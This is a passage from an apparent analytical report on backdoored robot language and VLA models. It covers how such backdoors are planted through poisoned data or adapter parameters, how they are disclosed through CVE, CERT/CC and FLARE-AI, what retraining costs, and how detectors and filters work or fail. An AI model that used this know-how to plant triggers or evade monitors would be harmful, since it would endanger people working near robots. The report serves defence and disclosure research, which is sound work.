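Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University attacked language models that write plans for robots, which are different from VLA models. Their paper, *MuTRAP*, was accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference. Given a task such as making coffee, the model produces a list of steps, and other software turns each step into movement. The attacker is limited to the robot's ready-made actions, but these can still be dangerous if the robot can pick up a knife.

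In the attack scenario, the robots share a large language model on a central server, and each robot has a small set of added parameters that adapts the model to its work. The attacker tampers only with these added parameters, either by supplying training data for them or by gaining access to the place where they are trained. Later, the attacker must also be able to get a trigger word into the robot's instructions.

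The trigger produced the harmful plan between 97% and 100% of the time in tests on seven open language models, the largest of which had about eight billion parameters. Without the trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared. The researchers also ran normal plans from five of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where average success was slightly higher after the attack than before it.

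Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. After the attack, one model's success at a computer task fell from 97% to 62%, while its success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. An owner who tested only a few tasks might notice a change but would have little reason to suspect sabotage, especially if some tasks had improved.

Al Nahian and colleagues also found that some backdoors activate by accident. In one set of tests on a model with ten conventional triggers, unrelated words set off the harmful response in 72% of cases. Such a backdoor is easier to discover but also more likely to hurt somebody before anyone understands what is wrong.

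In a staged demonstration, the researchers had a robot arm on a wheeled base act out a harmful plan, using a toy knife on a toy hand. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but it gives no success rate. The researchers tested no proprietary language models, and their data covered only household tasks, not tasks in hospitals or factories.

### How the researchers released their work

A company that receives a report of a software flaw normally wants to know who else has the details. The table compares five of these works on this and related points. The entry for *BadVLA* is based on the May 2025 preprint and its project page, except for the information about its code release, which comes from Li and colleagues. "Not stated" means that the work does not include the information, but the researchers may still have contacted developers.

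| Work | Notice to the model's developers | Ethics statement | Attack code | Poisoned checkpoints | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Not stated | Not stated | Released | Not stated | None, but tests existing ones |
| Li and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None, but tests existing ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not stated | Yes | Promised in February 2026 | Not stated | Suggestions, and tests existing ones |
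| Bühler and Schutera | Not stated | Not stated | Released, with datasets | Not stated | Suggestions only |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Suggestions only |

None of the five papers reports notifying the developers of the models it attacked. This is less of a lapse than it would be with a browser flaw, because when the finding is a method of attack, the developers may have nothing to fix. That excuse is weaker for Bühler and Schutera, who are partly concerned with how LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, relies on data from its community. The people who run a platform can change what data they accept, so this finding is the closest of the five to an ordinary vulnerability report.

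The table lists one ethics statement, a paragraph by Zhou and colleagues. They concede that others could misuse their method, and they recommend auditing models before distribution and "disclosure protocols" to inform users. They don't describe following such a protocol themselves. *ATAAT* (2026), another attack on VLA models, has a fuller ethics section. It describes physical tests with an emergency stop and limits on the arm's force, in which the only human participants were the researchers. Those precautions protect people in the laboratory. The section addresses misuse by readers only by emphasizing theoretical analysis and the method's avoidance of unintended movements.

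Researchers differ in how much code they release and when. Li and colleagues say their simulations followed each earlier method's "released implementation", which means that the *BadVLA* code was available to them within six months. The code let them test the attack on a model that its inventors hadn't tried, without having to reimplement it, and would have saved an attacker the same work. The project page for *Inject Once Survive Later* listed its code as "Coming Soon" in February 2026. Bühler and Schutera released their evaluation scripts, their datasets and the program that generates poisoned episodes.

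None of the five mentions releasing a backdoored checkpoint, but such files may be in circulation. In August 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed one model and four datasets that cited *AttackVLA* (2025). A citation doesn't show who uploaded a file or whether it has a backdoor. Someone who found one of these files without its documentation would have no simple way to find out.

No paper in the table presents a new defence that has been tested. Several report tests of existing defences, which mostly failed. In Li and colleagues' tests, the only defence that stopped the attack also stopped the robot from doing its normal tasks. A developer who had received advance notice of any of these papers would therefore have learned about a danger but not how to remove it.

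### How far the evidence reaches

All five works used models that anyone can download, and none reports an attack on a commercial robot product. The conclusion of *BadVLA* lists Google's RT-2 among the models tested, but the paper reports results only for OpenVLA and SpatialVLA. A reader who relied on the conclusion might think that researchers had compromised a Google model and could have notified the company.

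The tasks are also few and simple. LIBERO's four suites contain 40 tasks in total, and the physical tests of VLA models covered between one and three. Nobody has shown that the same backdoors would work in a warehouse, where lighting changes, people walk past and the robot's other software may override the model. They might work less well there, as TabVLA did when it moved from simulation to a real arm. Better models could make backdoors more effective, because a robot that follows its training more reliably may also follow the behavior an attacker added more reliably. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

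The published papers show that someone with access to a model's training, in some cases to only a small part of the data, can plant a backdoor that ordinary performance tests would probably miss. Separate groups have found this with different models, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to OpenVLA.

None of the five works reports a backdoor that somebody else had planted, whether in a public checkpoint, a public dataset or a robot already in use. None reports looking for one, so the absence of findings is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. Bühler and Schutera come closest to estimating the risk to a real dataset. They calculate that poisoning 1% of the 22,900 community episodes in LeRobot would take about 230 altered episodes, which an attacker could make from existing recordings without owning a robot. They don't know whether the attack would still work at that scale, or how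 few altered episodes an auditor could detect.

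## What gets reported, and to whom

Someone who finds a browser bug knows which product is faulty and which company to tell, but a new finding about backdoors in robot models may not concern a specific product. Even when it does, the product may be a checkpoint on a public website that builds on several other groups' work and runs in machines its publisher doesn't know about.

### Flaws in products and categories of weakness

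Security teams describe flaws at different levels of generality. A category of weakness is a mistake that recurs in many products, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. A vulnerability is one such mistake in a particular product, for instance a buffer overflow in certain versions of a browser. An instance is a single computer with the vulnerable version installed. CVE identifiers go mainly to vulnerabilities. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE programme, lists categories in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration.

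The difference matters in practice because CVE identifiers trigger much of the maintenance work, whereas a category helps programmers learn what to avoid but doesn't create a maintenance task. Spring and colleagues explain that scanning tools read the version of a piece of software and look up the identifiers that apply to it. Every entry in the US National Vulnerability Database must have a CVE identifier, so when federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in that database.

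The three robot cases correspond roughly to these levels. A new attack method resembles a category, because it describes a way to corrupt many models. A poisoned checkpoint resembles a product with a vulnerability. When a poisoned model has been deployed, each robot running it is an instance, and the model needs a separate report. A poisoned checkpoint can be reported to its publisher and an affected robot to its owner, but a new method concerns everyone who trains such models.

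### A thought experiment with CVE identifiers

Spring and colleagues conducted a thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to machine-learning flaws. They followed a flaw through six stages (discovery, intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response), once for learning algorithms and once for individual trained models. Their main example of an algorithm was gradient descent, the subject of CERT/CC's warning about misclassification, which has a CERT/CC number but no CVE identifier.

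For algorithms, they found difficulties at almost every stage. Analysts score a flaw's severity by its reasonable worst case. Because an algorithm might be running anywhere, including in a car, the gradient descent flaw gets the maximum score of 10. A coordinator would not know whom to notify, because no list exists of which products use which algorithms. The flaw would be public anyway, since machine-learning researchers work under what the paper calls a "zero notification paradigm" and publish without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. None of the five robot papers compared above mentions a warning either. At the last stage, even companies that learned exactly which of their systems were vulnerable might have no repair to apply.

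The algorithm MD5 already has a CVE identifier, CVE-2004-2761. MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Programs have used this fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the file, but researchers learned to construct different inputs with the same fingerprint. Every correct implementation has this fault because it is in the algorithm itself. Under the CVE rules in force in 2020, a specification gets a single identifier if there is no secure way to use it. Spring and colleagues concluded that the same rule covers gradient descent, because nobody knew how to use it to train a model that would resist these attacks.

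Several of the people at CERT/CC who discussed the question still preferred to treat gradient descent as a category of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, whereas the standards body that publishes MD5 can stand in for the vendor. Many organisations also require prompt fixes for anything with a CVE identifier, and the only known remedy here was to add general protections around the model. The paper does not resolve the disagreement.

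The MD5 precedent fits backdoor methods less well than it fits gradient descent. It applies only when there is no secure way to use an algorithm, and a model that an honest developer trains on clean data has no planted backdoor. Where a secure way exists, the 2020 rules call for a separate identifier for each product that doesn't follow it. They also exclude any product that is neither publicly available nor open to licensing, such as a backdoored model that has never left a laboratory. Under those rules, the *BadVLA* method and any test models that the researchers kept private would probably not have qualified for an identifier, but a poisoned checkpoint on a public site probably would have.

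Trained models were easier to fit into the system because a model has a version and can stay in use for years. The example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two popular object detectors, both free to download. An identifier tied to those detectors could come with specific advice, such as requiring staff to wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras.

Spring and colleagues also saw drawbacks. They expected up to several hundred new identifiers a year, most of them rated critical. That would add little to the roughly 20,000 assigned in 2019, but it would create a lot of urgent work for the people handling them. Researchers might share fewer models if an identifier looked like a mark against their work. Every machine-learning product would also carry an open identifier, because a determined attacker could fool any trained model then known.

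This last drawback hardly applies to backdoors, since a planted backdoor is only in one file and the files derived from it. With an identifier for the original file, an integrator would know which checkpoint to stop using, even if nobody could repair it.

### Identifiers and warnings in practice

Few flaws in trained models have received CVE identifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports only one in the national database as of September 2022. It concerned Proofpoint's email filter, which an attacker could evade by copying its model. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, counted two. The second let an attacker run code through a language model.

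Both counts leave out a case that Spring and colleagues had found, a 2019 identifier for Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking phones by face recognition. Apple said it addressed the problem by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It didn't release details, but the case suggests the ordinary process can work for a trained model when one company makes the model, ships the product and accepts the fault as its own. A robot maker that trains its own VLA model and updates its own machines would be in much the same position.

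Models may have many flaws even when few are reported. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* suggests that, without settled disclosure norms, organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems and may spend too little on looking for them.

CERT/CC has handled some AI cases itself. In November 2023 its parent body at Carnegie Mellon University created a team to analyse and respond to AI threats and incidents (*Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*). The following April, CERT/CC published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), a warning about Keras, a software library for building models. A model made for an older version of the library could contain hidden code, which might run with the same permissions as the application using the model. CERT/CC pointed out that someone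 could tamper with a popular model in this way and redistribute it, compromising the applications that depend on it.

The Keras case closely resembles the poisoned-file case. Existing practice could deal with it because the weakness was in the library, which had maintainers, and CERT/CC could name the affected versions (those before 2.13). A backdoor in a model's weights needs no hidden code, so a newer version of the library would still load it normally.

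CERT/CC can warn the public about a flaw that has no CVE identifier. According to Cattell and colleagues, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note in 2019, but the flaw didn't get a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues confirm that some of CERT/CC's notes describe problems outside CVE's scope.

### Who could act on a report

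A company installs a robot arm in a warehouse and runs it with a fine-tuned checkpoint it downloaded, which was built on another group's pretrained model. If someone then finds a backdoor in the model, at least six parties could do something about it.

| Party | What it can do | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset host | Withdraw the poisoned recordings | Change models already trained on them |
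| Pretraining group | Look for the source and warn users | Identify everybody who has a copy |
| Model hub | Remove the file or attach a warning | Recall copies or recognise every renamed version |
| Fine-tuner | Withdraw its version and tell its own users | Inspect training data that it never received |
| Integrator | Warn customers and disable the model | Find the cause without help from the model's makers |
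| Robot operator | Switch the robot off or keep people away | Learn which model it runs, unless the integrator says |

When the backdoored model is already running on robots in use, it makes sense to tell the integrator and the operator at the same time as the model's developers, or before them. The parties that can act fastest tend to know the least about the model. An operator can stop a robot arm within minutes but may never have heard of the checkpoint it runs. The pretraining group is better placed to explain the backdoor, but emailing that group does not immediately protect the person standing next to the arm.

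When someone reports poisoned data, the dataset host needs to find out which contributor supplied the bad recordings and notify everyone who trained on them. Identifying the contributor may be difficult if the dataset pools recordings from many sources. Cattell and colleagues cite the withdrawal of LAION-5B, a large image dataset, as a sign that the field needs better ways of managing its data. Withdrawing a dataset prevents new downloads but doesn't change models already trained on it.

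Notifying everyone affected is hardest when people copy weights freely. A hub may have a download count for a file, but no record of what users did with it afterwards. Spring and colleagues found that no list exists of which vendors use which models or their derivatives, and they call keeping track of them all "a non-trivial task". One of the two detectors in their T-shirt example, for instance, began as a MATLAB program, and its developers and others had since produced versions for several machine-learning frameworks.

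Fine-tuning makes copies of a poisoned checkpoint harder to find. A hub with a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint can find exact copies, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Models adapted with low-rank adaptation might be easier to trace, because some developers distribute the added weights separately from the original ones. Merging the two sets of weights, or retraining the whole model, produces a file that no longer matches.

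Closed models have almost the opposite problem. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, so they may struggle to say exactly what is faulty. But the company that runs the model can replace it for all its customers at once. A robot that calls a model on its maker's server is therefore easier to fix than one that runs a downloaded copy, as long as the maker accepts the report.

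### How software handles flaws with many vendors

Software security has long dealt with flaws that affect many companies at once. When a communication protocol such as Bluetooth has a flaw, every device that follows the protocol has that flaw too. In multi-party disclosure, a coordinator works out which vendors are affected, gives them the report in confidence and tries to arrange a common publication date. CERT/CC has an online platform for this called VINCE. In 2022 its parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, published Vultron, a formal protocol that describes the process as a series of defined states so that participants can track a case's status.

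Even in ordinary software, it is difficult to find everyone who needs to be told. Spring and colleagues note that companies already struggle to identify which of their products contain a particular shared library. The industry's main answer is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For a robot, the list could name the checkpoint, the model it was fine-tuned from and the datasets used to train both. An operator who heard about a poisoned file could then check the list for it.

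One obstacle is that vendors may refuse to reveal which models they use on the grounds that this is confidential business information. Spring and colleagues expected this objection for algorithms. Another obstacle, according to Cattell and colleagues, is that training datasets that keep changing lack the kind of established monitoring tools that exist for software components.

Without such lists, a coordinator can privately warn the well-known users of a poisoned checkpoint but not the rest, who will learn of the problem only when the warning becomes public. CSET, in *Securing AI*, argues that disclosure focuses too much on informing vendors and should do more to inform the users of machine-learning systems. This seems right for openly shared robot models, because the users who most need a warning may be ones no vendor can identify. The free copying of weights is also a reason to keep the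 private stage of disclosure short.

### Reporting channels built for AI

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to report flaws in AI, mostly with chatbots and similar systems in mind. Applying these proposals to robots raises the questions of whether reports would reach the companies that build and install the robots, and whether the proposals cover findings about a method.

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "intent and scope" of a model, and expect the vendor to state both in a model card, a document that describes what the model is for. The reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs the model shouldn't have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter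 can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data the vendor doesn't want to show the reporter.

The panel is useful because machine-learning models often make mistakes, and a vendor can easily dismiss a reported backdoor as another one. Someone who knows the backdoor's trigger can easily supply convincing samples, which someone who only suspects a backdoor does not have.

Relying on model cards causes further problems. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a base model meant for others to adapt may have a card so sparse that it effectively excludes many flaws. Many robot checkpoints are base models in this sense. The procedure also sends the report to the vendor for a decision, which is unsuitable if the person who uploaded the checkpoint planted the backdoor. And because every report concerns a particular model and its card, the procedure has no obvious way to handle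 a new attack method.

In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page of the hacker group AI Village, Sven Cattell described the process as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE system for machine learning and said it was largely untested. The group tried parts of it at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where hundreds of people looked for flaws in a language model.

In 2025, 34 authors made a broader proposal, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It includes a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Its main new institution would be a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected: data providers, developers, model hubs, application makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. This list covers most of the parties in the warehouse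 example but doesn't name robot makers or operators, though an integrator could perhaps count as an application maker.

The proposal is particularly concerned with "transferable" flaws, which affect multiple systems because those systems are similar. A trick that works on one company's chatbot will often work on a competitor's. A planted backdoor spreads through copying and shared training data, so an obscure fine-tuned copy of a poisoned robot model may have the backdoor even if a competitor's very similar model does not. The centre would therefore need to know which models descend from which. Longpre and Appel concede that companies often put models into products without the public knowing, which makes it hard to list everyone who should receive a report.

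### FLARE-AI and its link to CERT/CC

Part of this proposal now exists as working software. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source reporting system that lets a person fill in one form and send it to several organisations. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several incident databases. Four are run by companies that accept reports only about their own products. The forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on MITRE's. Only three systems allow anonymous reports, and eight have some process for sharing a report with other organisations.

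This leads to a lot of repeated work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many researchers tell only one company.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the system does not accept. The answers determine which further questions appear. A report can have up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory. The system then suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the reporter chooses among them.

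A poisoned robot checkpoint would fit this form reasonably well. The reporter could name the file, explain that an attacker could use it, and select physical harm as a possible effect. Dealing with copies of the checkpoint after the report is harder. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, which are the main ways a robot backdoor would spread.

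Robots don't seem to have been a priority in the design. In 2025 the developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. These included Hugging Face, which hosts robot models and datasets, and NVIDIA and Google, which develop robot models, but no company whose main business is robots. The paper describes the possible recipients as AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. Zhu and colleagues present the system as a channel for flaws in general-purpose AI. It isn't obvious whether a model that only moves a robot arm counts as general-purpose, but the form accepts any AI system and any kind of flaw.

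FLARE-AI can also accept some findings about methods, if the reporter ties them to a system. The paper's sample report describes a technique for extracting part of OpenAI's language models through the company's public interface. OpenAI was a sensible recipient because it ran the service and could change it. For *BadVLA*, a reporter could enter OpenVLA as the affected system, but its developers had published a sound model. Bühler and Schutera's finding suits the form better, because they could have named LeRobot as the affected system. A technique that applies to robot models in general has no entry that fits, so FLARE-AI would have no basis for routing the report.

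At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One of its connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the AI incident team review the reports and, where they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says that people who report a flaw in one model usually don't check whether other vendors and integrators have it too.

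CERT/CC staff published a report in 2024 on the lessons of coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws, but many AI researchers don't know the organisation could help them. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI researchers they spoke to were even less aware of such coordinators than software security experts were.

For robot backdoors, CERT/CC may currently be the most useful single recipient. It can contact integrators the finder has never heard of, and it doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever uploaded a file. It could also publish a note about a new attack method without finding a vendor first, as it did for gradient descent. Such a note would appear where security teams look and would warn people who train or install robot models, although it wouldn't oblige anyone to act.

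## What a fix means when the flaw is in the trained model

Two of the six conditions for coordinated disclosure are that a fix takes weeks and that delivering it costs little. Some backdoored robot models fail both conditions because they have to be retrained, which is a common objection to using coordinated disclosure for these models. In other cases, the owner only has to stop using one file. Where retraining is necessary, the training run may be the easy part, because nobody knows which data to leave out or how to check that the backdoor is gone.

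To fix a browser bug, a programmer changes some lines of code, reruns the proof of concept to confirm that it no longer works, tests the affected parts of the program and ships the update. A backdoored model has no faulty lines to change. Any change to its weights could affect every task the robot does, so the developer has to retest them all. The developer also needs the trigger to repeat the proof of concept, because without it a repaired model and an unrepaired one behave alike.

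### Going back to a clean copy

Patching does not always mean retraining. The best counterexample is a case where someone downloads a clean model, plants a backdoor in it and uploads the result under a similar name. The hub removes the bad copy, and users download the original, ideally checking its digital fingerprint against one that the original developer has published. Anyone who fine-tuned the bad copy has to repeat that work on the original.

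A developer whose own training data was poisoned may also be able to restore an earlier version of the model. Training runs in stages, and developers usually save checkpoints along the way. If the poisoned recordings entered only in the last stage, the developer can return to the checkpoint before it and repeat that stage without them. Until the new run finishes, the model lacks whatever it had learned in that stage.

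Rolling back to a clean checkpoint requires knowing when the tampering happened. If the poisoned recordings were in the training data from the beginning, every checkpoint is suspect. Withdrawing a model file also does not remove the copies already running on robots.

### What retraining costs

If no clean copy of the model exists, the developer has to remove the suspect data and train again. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports a training time of 14 days on 64 A100 graphics processors, or about 21,500 processor-hours. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports only about 39 hours on the same number of A100s, or about 2,500 processor-hours.

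*MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes an open robot model from the research institute Ai2, is a better guide to current costs. The model's developers used H100 processors, which are newer than the A100. The prices below assume $2 per H100-hour, the rate *Olmo 3* (2025) used to calculate the cost of training a language model.

| Stage | Processor-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5,760 | $11,520 |
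| Post-training | 2,304 | $4,608 |
| Fine-tuning for one kind of robot | 1,152 or 2,304 | $2,304 or $4,608 |
| Total | 9,216 or 10,368 | $18,432 or $20,736 |

The three stages take 162 hours when run one after another, just under a week. The earlier *MolmoAct* (2025) needed 9,728 processor-hours for pretraining alone. *TBD-VLA* (2026) reports about 1,600 A100-hours of pretraining, while *GR00T N1* (2025) reports roughly 50,000 H100-hours for NVIDIA's first humanoid model, which would cost $100,000 at the same price. These figures show only the rough scale, because an hour on one chip isn't equivalent to an hour on another. But a company that sells robots can afford even the largest, and the computing fits easily into the 45 to 120 days that software deadlines allow.

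Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, call retraining impractical for models with billions of parameters, because it takes so much computation and the retrained model may generalise less well. They instead built a filter that masks suspicious parts of the camera image and reconstructs them before the image reaches the model. Whether retraining is practical depends on who has to do it. The group that trained MolmoAct2 has the data and the processors, but an integrator that downloaded the checkpoint may have neither.

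Counting only the final training run can also understate the work. In *LAP* (2026), each final model took about 50 hours on 64 of Google's own chips, but the project's large-scale training runs, including its copies of rival models, took more than 4,000 hours in total. A repair repeats a known training recipe, so it shouldn't need much of that exploration unless the recipe stops working well once the data is removed.

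Robot developers start from a vision-language model that someone else has usually paid to train. If that model were poisoned, replacing it would be more expensive. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter language model at $2.75 million. That model is larger than the ones in most robot models, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

None of this helps a developer who doesn't know which training data to remove. Bühler and Schutera's backdoor needed only three bad recordings among 320 good ones. A developer who suspects one contributor can drop everything that person supplied and accept that the model will lose some skill. Without a suspect, the developer may retrain on the same poisoned data.

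*VLA-Forget* (2026) proposes a way to make a finished model unlearn unwanted behaviour it picked up from some of its demonstrations, without full retraining. Most existing unlearning methods were designed for models that handle one kind of data, and they apply only partly to VLA models. Developers also still have to find the bad data, because unlearning needs a target.

### What comes after the training run

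A retrained model is a new model, so someone has to check that it still works. Testing it in simulation takes little compute. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a study of related models that also predict what the robot will see next, reports that 500 simulated trials take 5.5 to 5.9 hours on four processors. This is at most 24 processor-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used for training.

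Such tests prove little, however. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLA models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so an integrator can't rely on the developer's benchmark and has to test the repaired model on its own robots in its own building. These trials also take up staff time. The physical tests in *LAP* took about 24 hours with a human supervising, and a robot that will work beside strangers would presumably need more testing than a research paper does.

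Any safety training has to be repeated too. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which describes one method, lists a separate training run for each environment. The runs range from 4 processor-hours for a simple driving task to 700 for one in which a robot fetches objects.

The work needed for a fix grows with the number of derived models. Fine-tuning on the target robot is the default, according to Kadam and Parsa, so everyone who adapted the poisoned model has to adapt its replacement. At 1,152 processor-hours each, seven adaptations of MolmoAct2 would use as much computing as the model's pretraining and post-training together. Many adaptations need much less, and the developers of GR00T N1 tested fine-tuning parts of their model on a single graphics card. But each adapted model has a different owner, who needs to learn of the problem and find time for the work. Some owners will have lost interest in the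 project or left the company.

Fixing a trained model differs most clearly from fixing software in how the fix reaches users. A browser update replaces the faulty program on each user's machine, but a corrected base model replaces nothing until each integrator rebuilds its own version from it. File size is not the obstacle, since OpenVLA's weights take up about 15 gigabytes of memory and anyone can download that much.

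### Repairing the weights without starting again

The easiest fix for an integrator to try is fine-tuning the model on clean data, which it probably planned to do anyway. In February 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that a planted backdoor can persist through later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data does weaken some backdoors, but an integrator that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has worked.

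Another approach is to remove or overwrite the parts of the model that look suspicious. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this. Pruning, which removes those parts, ruined the model. The pruned model failed all 500 trials in one suite of ordinary tasks.

Their second method reset a fifth of the model's modules to the values in a clean copy. It hardly affected the *BadVLA* backdoor. With the backdoor that Zhou and colleagues had planted, the trigger still destroyed between 21% and 99% of normal performance after the reset, depending on the suite, and 60% on average. Zhou and colleagues had tested the same kind of reset on their own backdoor and found that the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. The two groups scored the attack slightly differently, but neither result is good enough for someone who has to stand next to the robot. The method also requires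 a clean copy, and an owner who has one may do better to go back to it.

*TMT* (2026), a paper mainly about detection, describes a more promising repair. The researchers kept a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher and trained a second copy as its student. They recorded how the teacher moved in ordinary scenes, then trained the student to make the same movements whether or not the trigger was present. The correct movements come from the backdoored model itself, so the repair doesn't require a clean copy. In simulation, with three different backdoors, the success rate with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

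The researchers describe this evaluation as preliminary. The method is also limited because the person making the repair needs the trigger to produce the paired scenes. A finder who knows the trigger can give the developer what it needs for a fairly quick repair, much as a good bug report does for a program, but a finder who only suspects a backdoor can't. The training also corrects the model's response only to triggers that somebody has supplied, and the model could contain a second one.

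### Catching the trigger while the robot works

If nobody can repair the weights soon, the owner can inspect the model's inputs instead. Simple filters do little. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues tried adding noise to the camera images and making small changes to the instructions, but their attack still succeeded about 76% of the time, the same as without a filter. Asking a separate language model to pick out suspicious instructions reduced the success rate to 55%.

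TrustVLA, a defence by Fu and colleagues, monitors the model's internal signals instead. It needs only a few ordinary runs to calculate a risk score R and a threshold τ that R rarely exceeds in normal scenes. It then works in four steps.

1. For each new camera image X, it calculates R(X). If R(X) ≤ τ, the robot proceeds as usual.
2. If R(X) > τ, it hides small regions of the image in turn and looks for one whose removal brings the score back to τ or below.
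3. It fills that region in to match its surroundings and gives the altered image to the model.
4. If no region passes the test, it reports a fault so that the robot can stop.

The owner doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like or retrain anything. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, success with the *BadVLA* trigger present rose from zero to 90% on average, and with Zhou and colleagues' backdoor it rose from zero to 94%. There were no false alarms in 2,000 ordinary trials of each backdoored model.

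The results were weaker on a real arm. Fu and colleagues tested a backdoored π₀.₅ on two tasks, putting toy strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the trigger present, the model succeeded in one of 30 trials on each task, and TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 17 and 28, so the defence recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger. An untampered model succeeded in 26 and 30, so the poisoning had also made the robot worse at ordinary tasks, and no filter can repair that damage.

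The defence also takes time. In ordinary simulated runs, monitoring took 6 to 21 milliseconds each time the model chose its next movements, a step that lasts a little over 100 milliseconds. Searching for the trigger takes longer, roughly 0.4 seconds per search as implied by Fu and colleagues, who report only averages. That is long enough to matter if the arm keeps moving during the search.

TrustVLA may also work only against the attacks it was developed on. *TMT* tested it against two other attacks. GoBA steers the robot towards a goal the attacker has chosen, and DropVLA, which earlier papers call TabVLA, makes the gripper open. The paper's own detector learns what the model's internal signals look like in ordinary runs and how they normally change from layer to layer. The researchers trained it on three tasks and tested both detectors on seven others.

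| Attack | TMT: triggers detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: triggers detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83% | 8.6% | 18% | 51% |
| DropVLA | 74% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The TMT researchers set up the rival detectors themselves and call the comparison post hoc, so it may favour their method. Still, a fall from 100% to less than 1% is too large for careless tuning to explain. Fu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers that the robot sees, and exclude attackers who design a backdoor to evade the defence.

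At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 200 tasks in a shift would stop about 17 times for no reason, and its operators might well switch the detector off. TMT did better on a real arm, where it caught every GoBA trigger and raised no false alarms in two tasks of 30 runs each. But even if there were no false alarms in 60 ordinary runs, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

Backdoor triggers are easier to detect on tasks the detector was trained on. TMT caught every DropVLA trigger and 95% of GoBA's when it was trained on all the tasks. A factory robot that repeats a few jobs is therefore a better candidate for monitoring than a household robot. On unfamiliar tasks, TMT detected DropVLA an average of nearly six decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the robot may have dropped what it was holding.

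Both detectors read the model's internal signals, so only someone who runs the model on their own computers can use them. If the robot calls a model on its maker's server, the maker has to install the detector.

### Limiting what the robot can do

The remaining interim measures work independently of the model. An operator can lower the arm's maximum speed, cap the force it may apply, fence off part of its workspace or take sharp tools out of its reach. If a separate controller enforces these limits, they apply to every command the model sends, whatever the trigger is and whether or not the fault is a backdoor.

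A speed limit is a good example because its effect is easy to calculate. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the energy to a sixteenth. It also gives a bystander four times as long to get out of the way. The operator can apply the limit on the day the warning arrives, whereas getting a retrained model takes at least a week.

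Safety limits slow a robot's work and make some jobs impossible. For example, a robot can't lift heavy boxes under a force limit meant to protect a hand. The limits also work only if the model can't override the controller that enforces them.

Physical limits are weakest against attacks that look like ordinary work. *TMT* explains that GoBA is hard to detect because each movement is plausible by itself and only the goal is wrong. A robot that gently puts the wrong medicine in a patient's tray breaks no limit on speed or force. For such tasks, the operator may need to have a person check the result, or stop using the robot until the model is replaced.

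Operators can also make it harder to present a trigger. At sites closed to the public, they can restrict who gives the robot instructions and keep visitors' belongings out of its view.

### When no single product is broken

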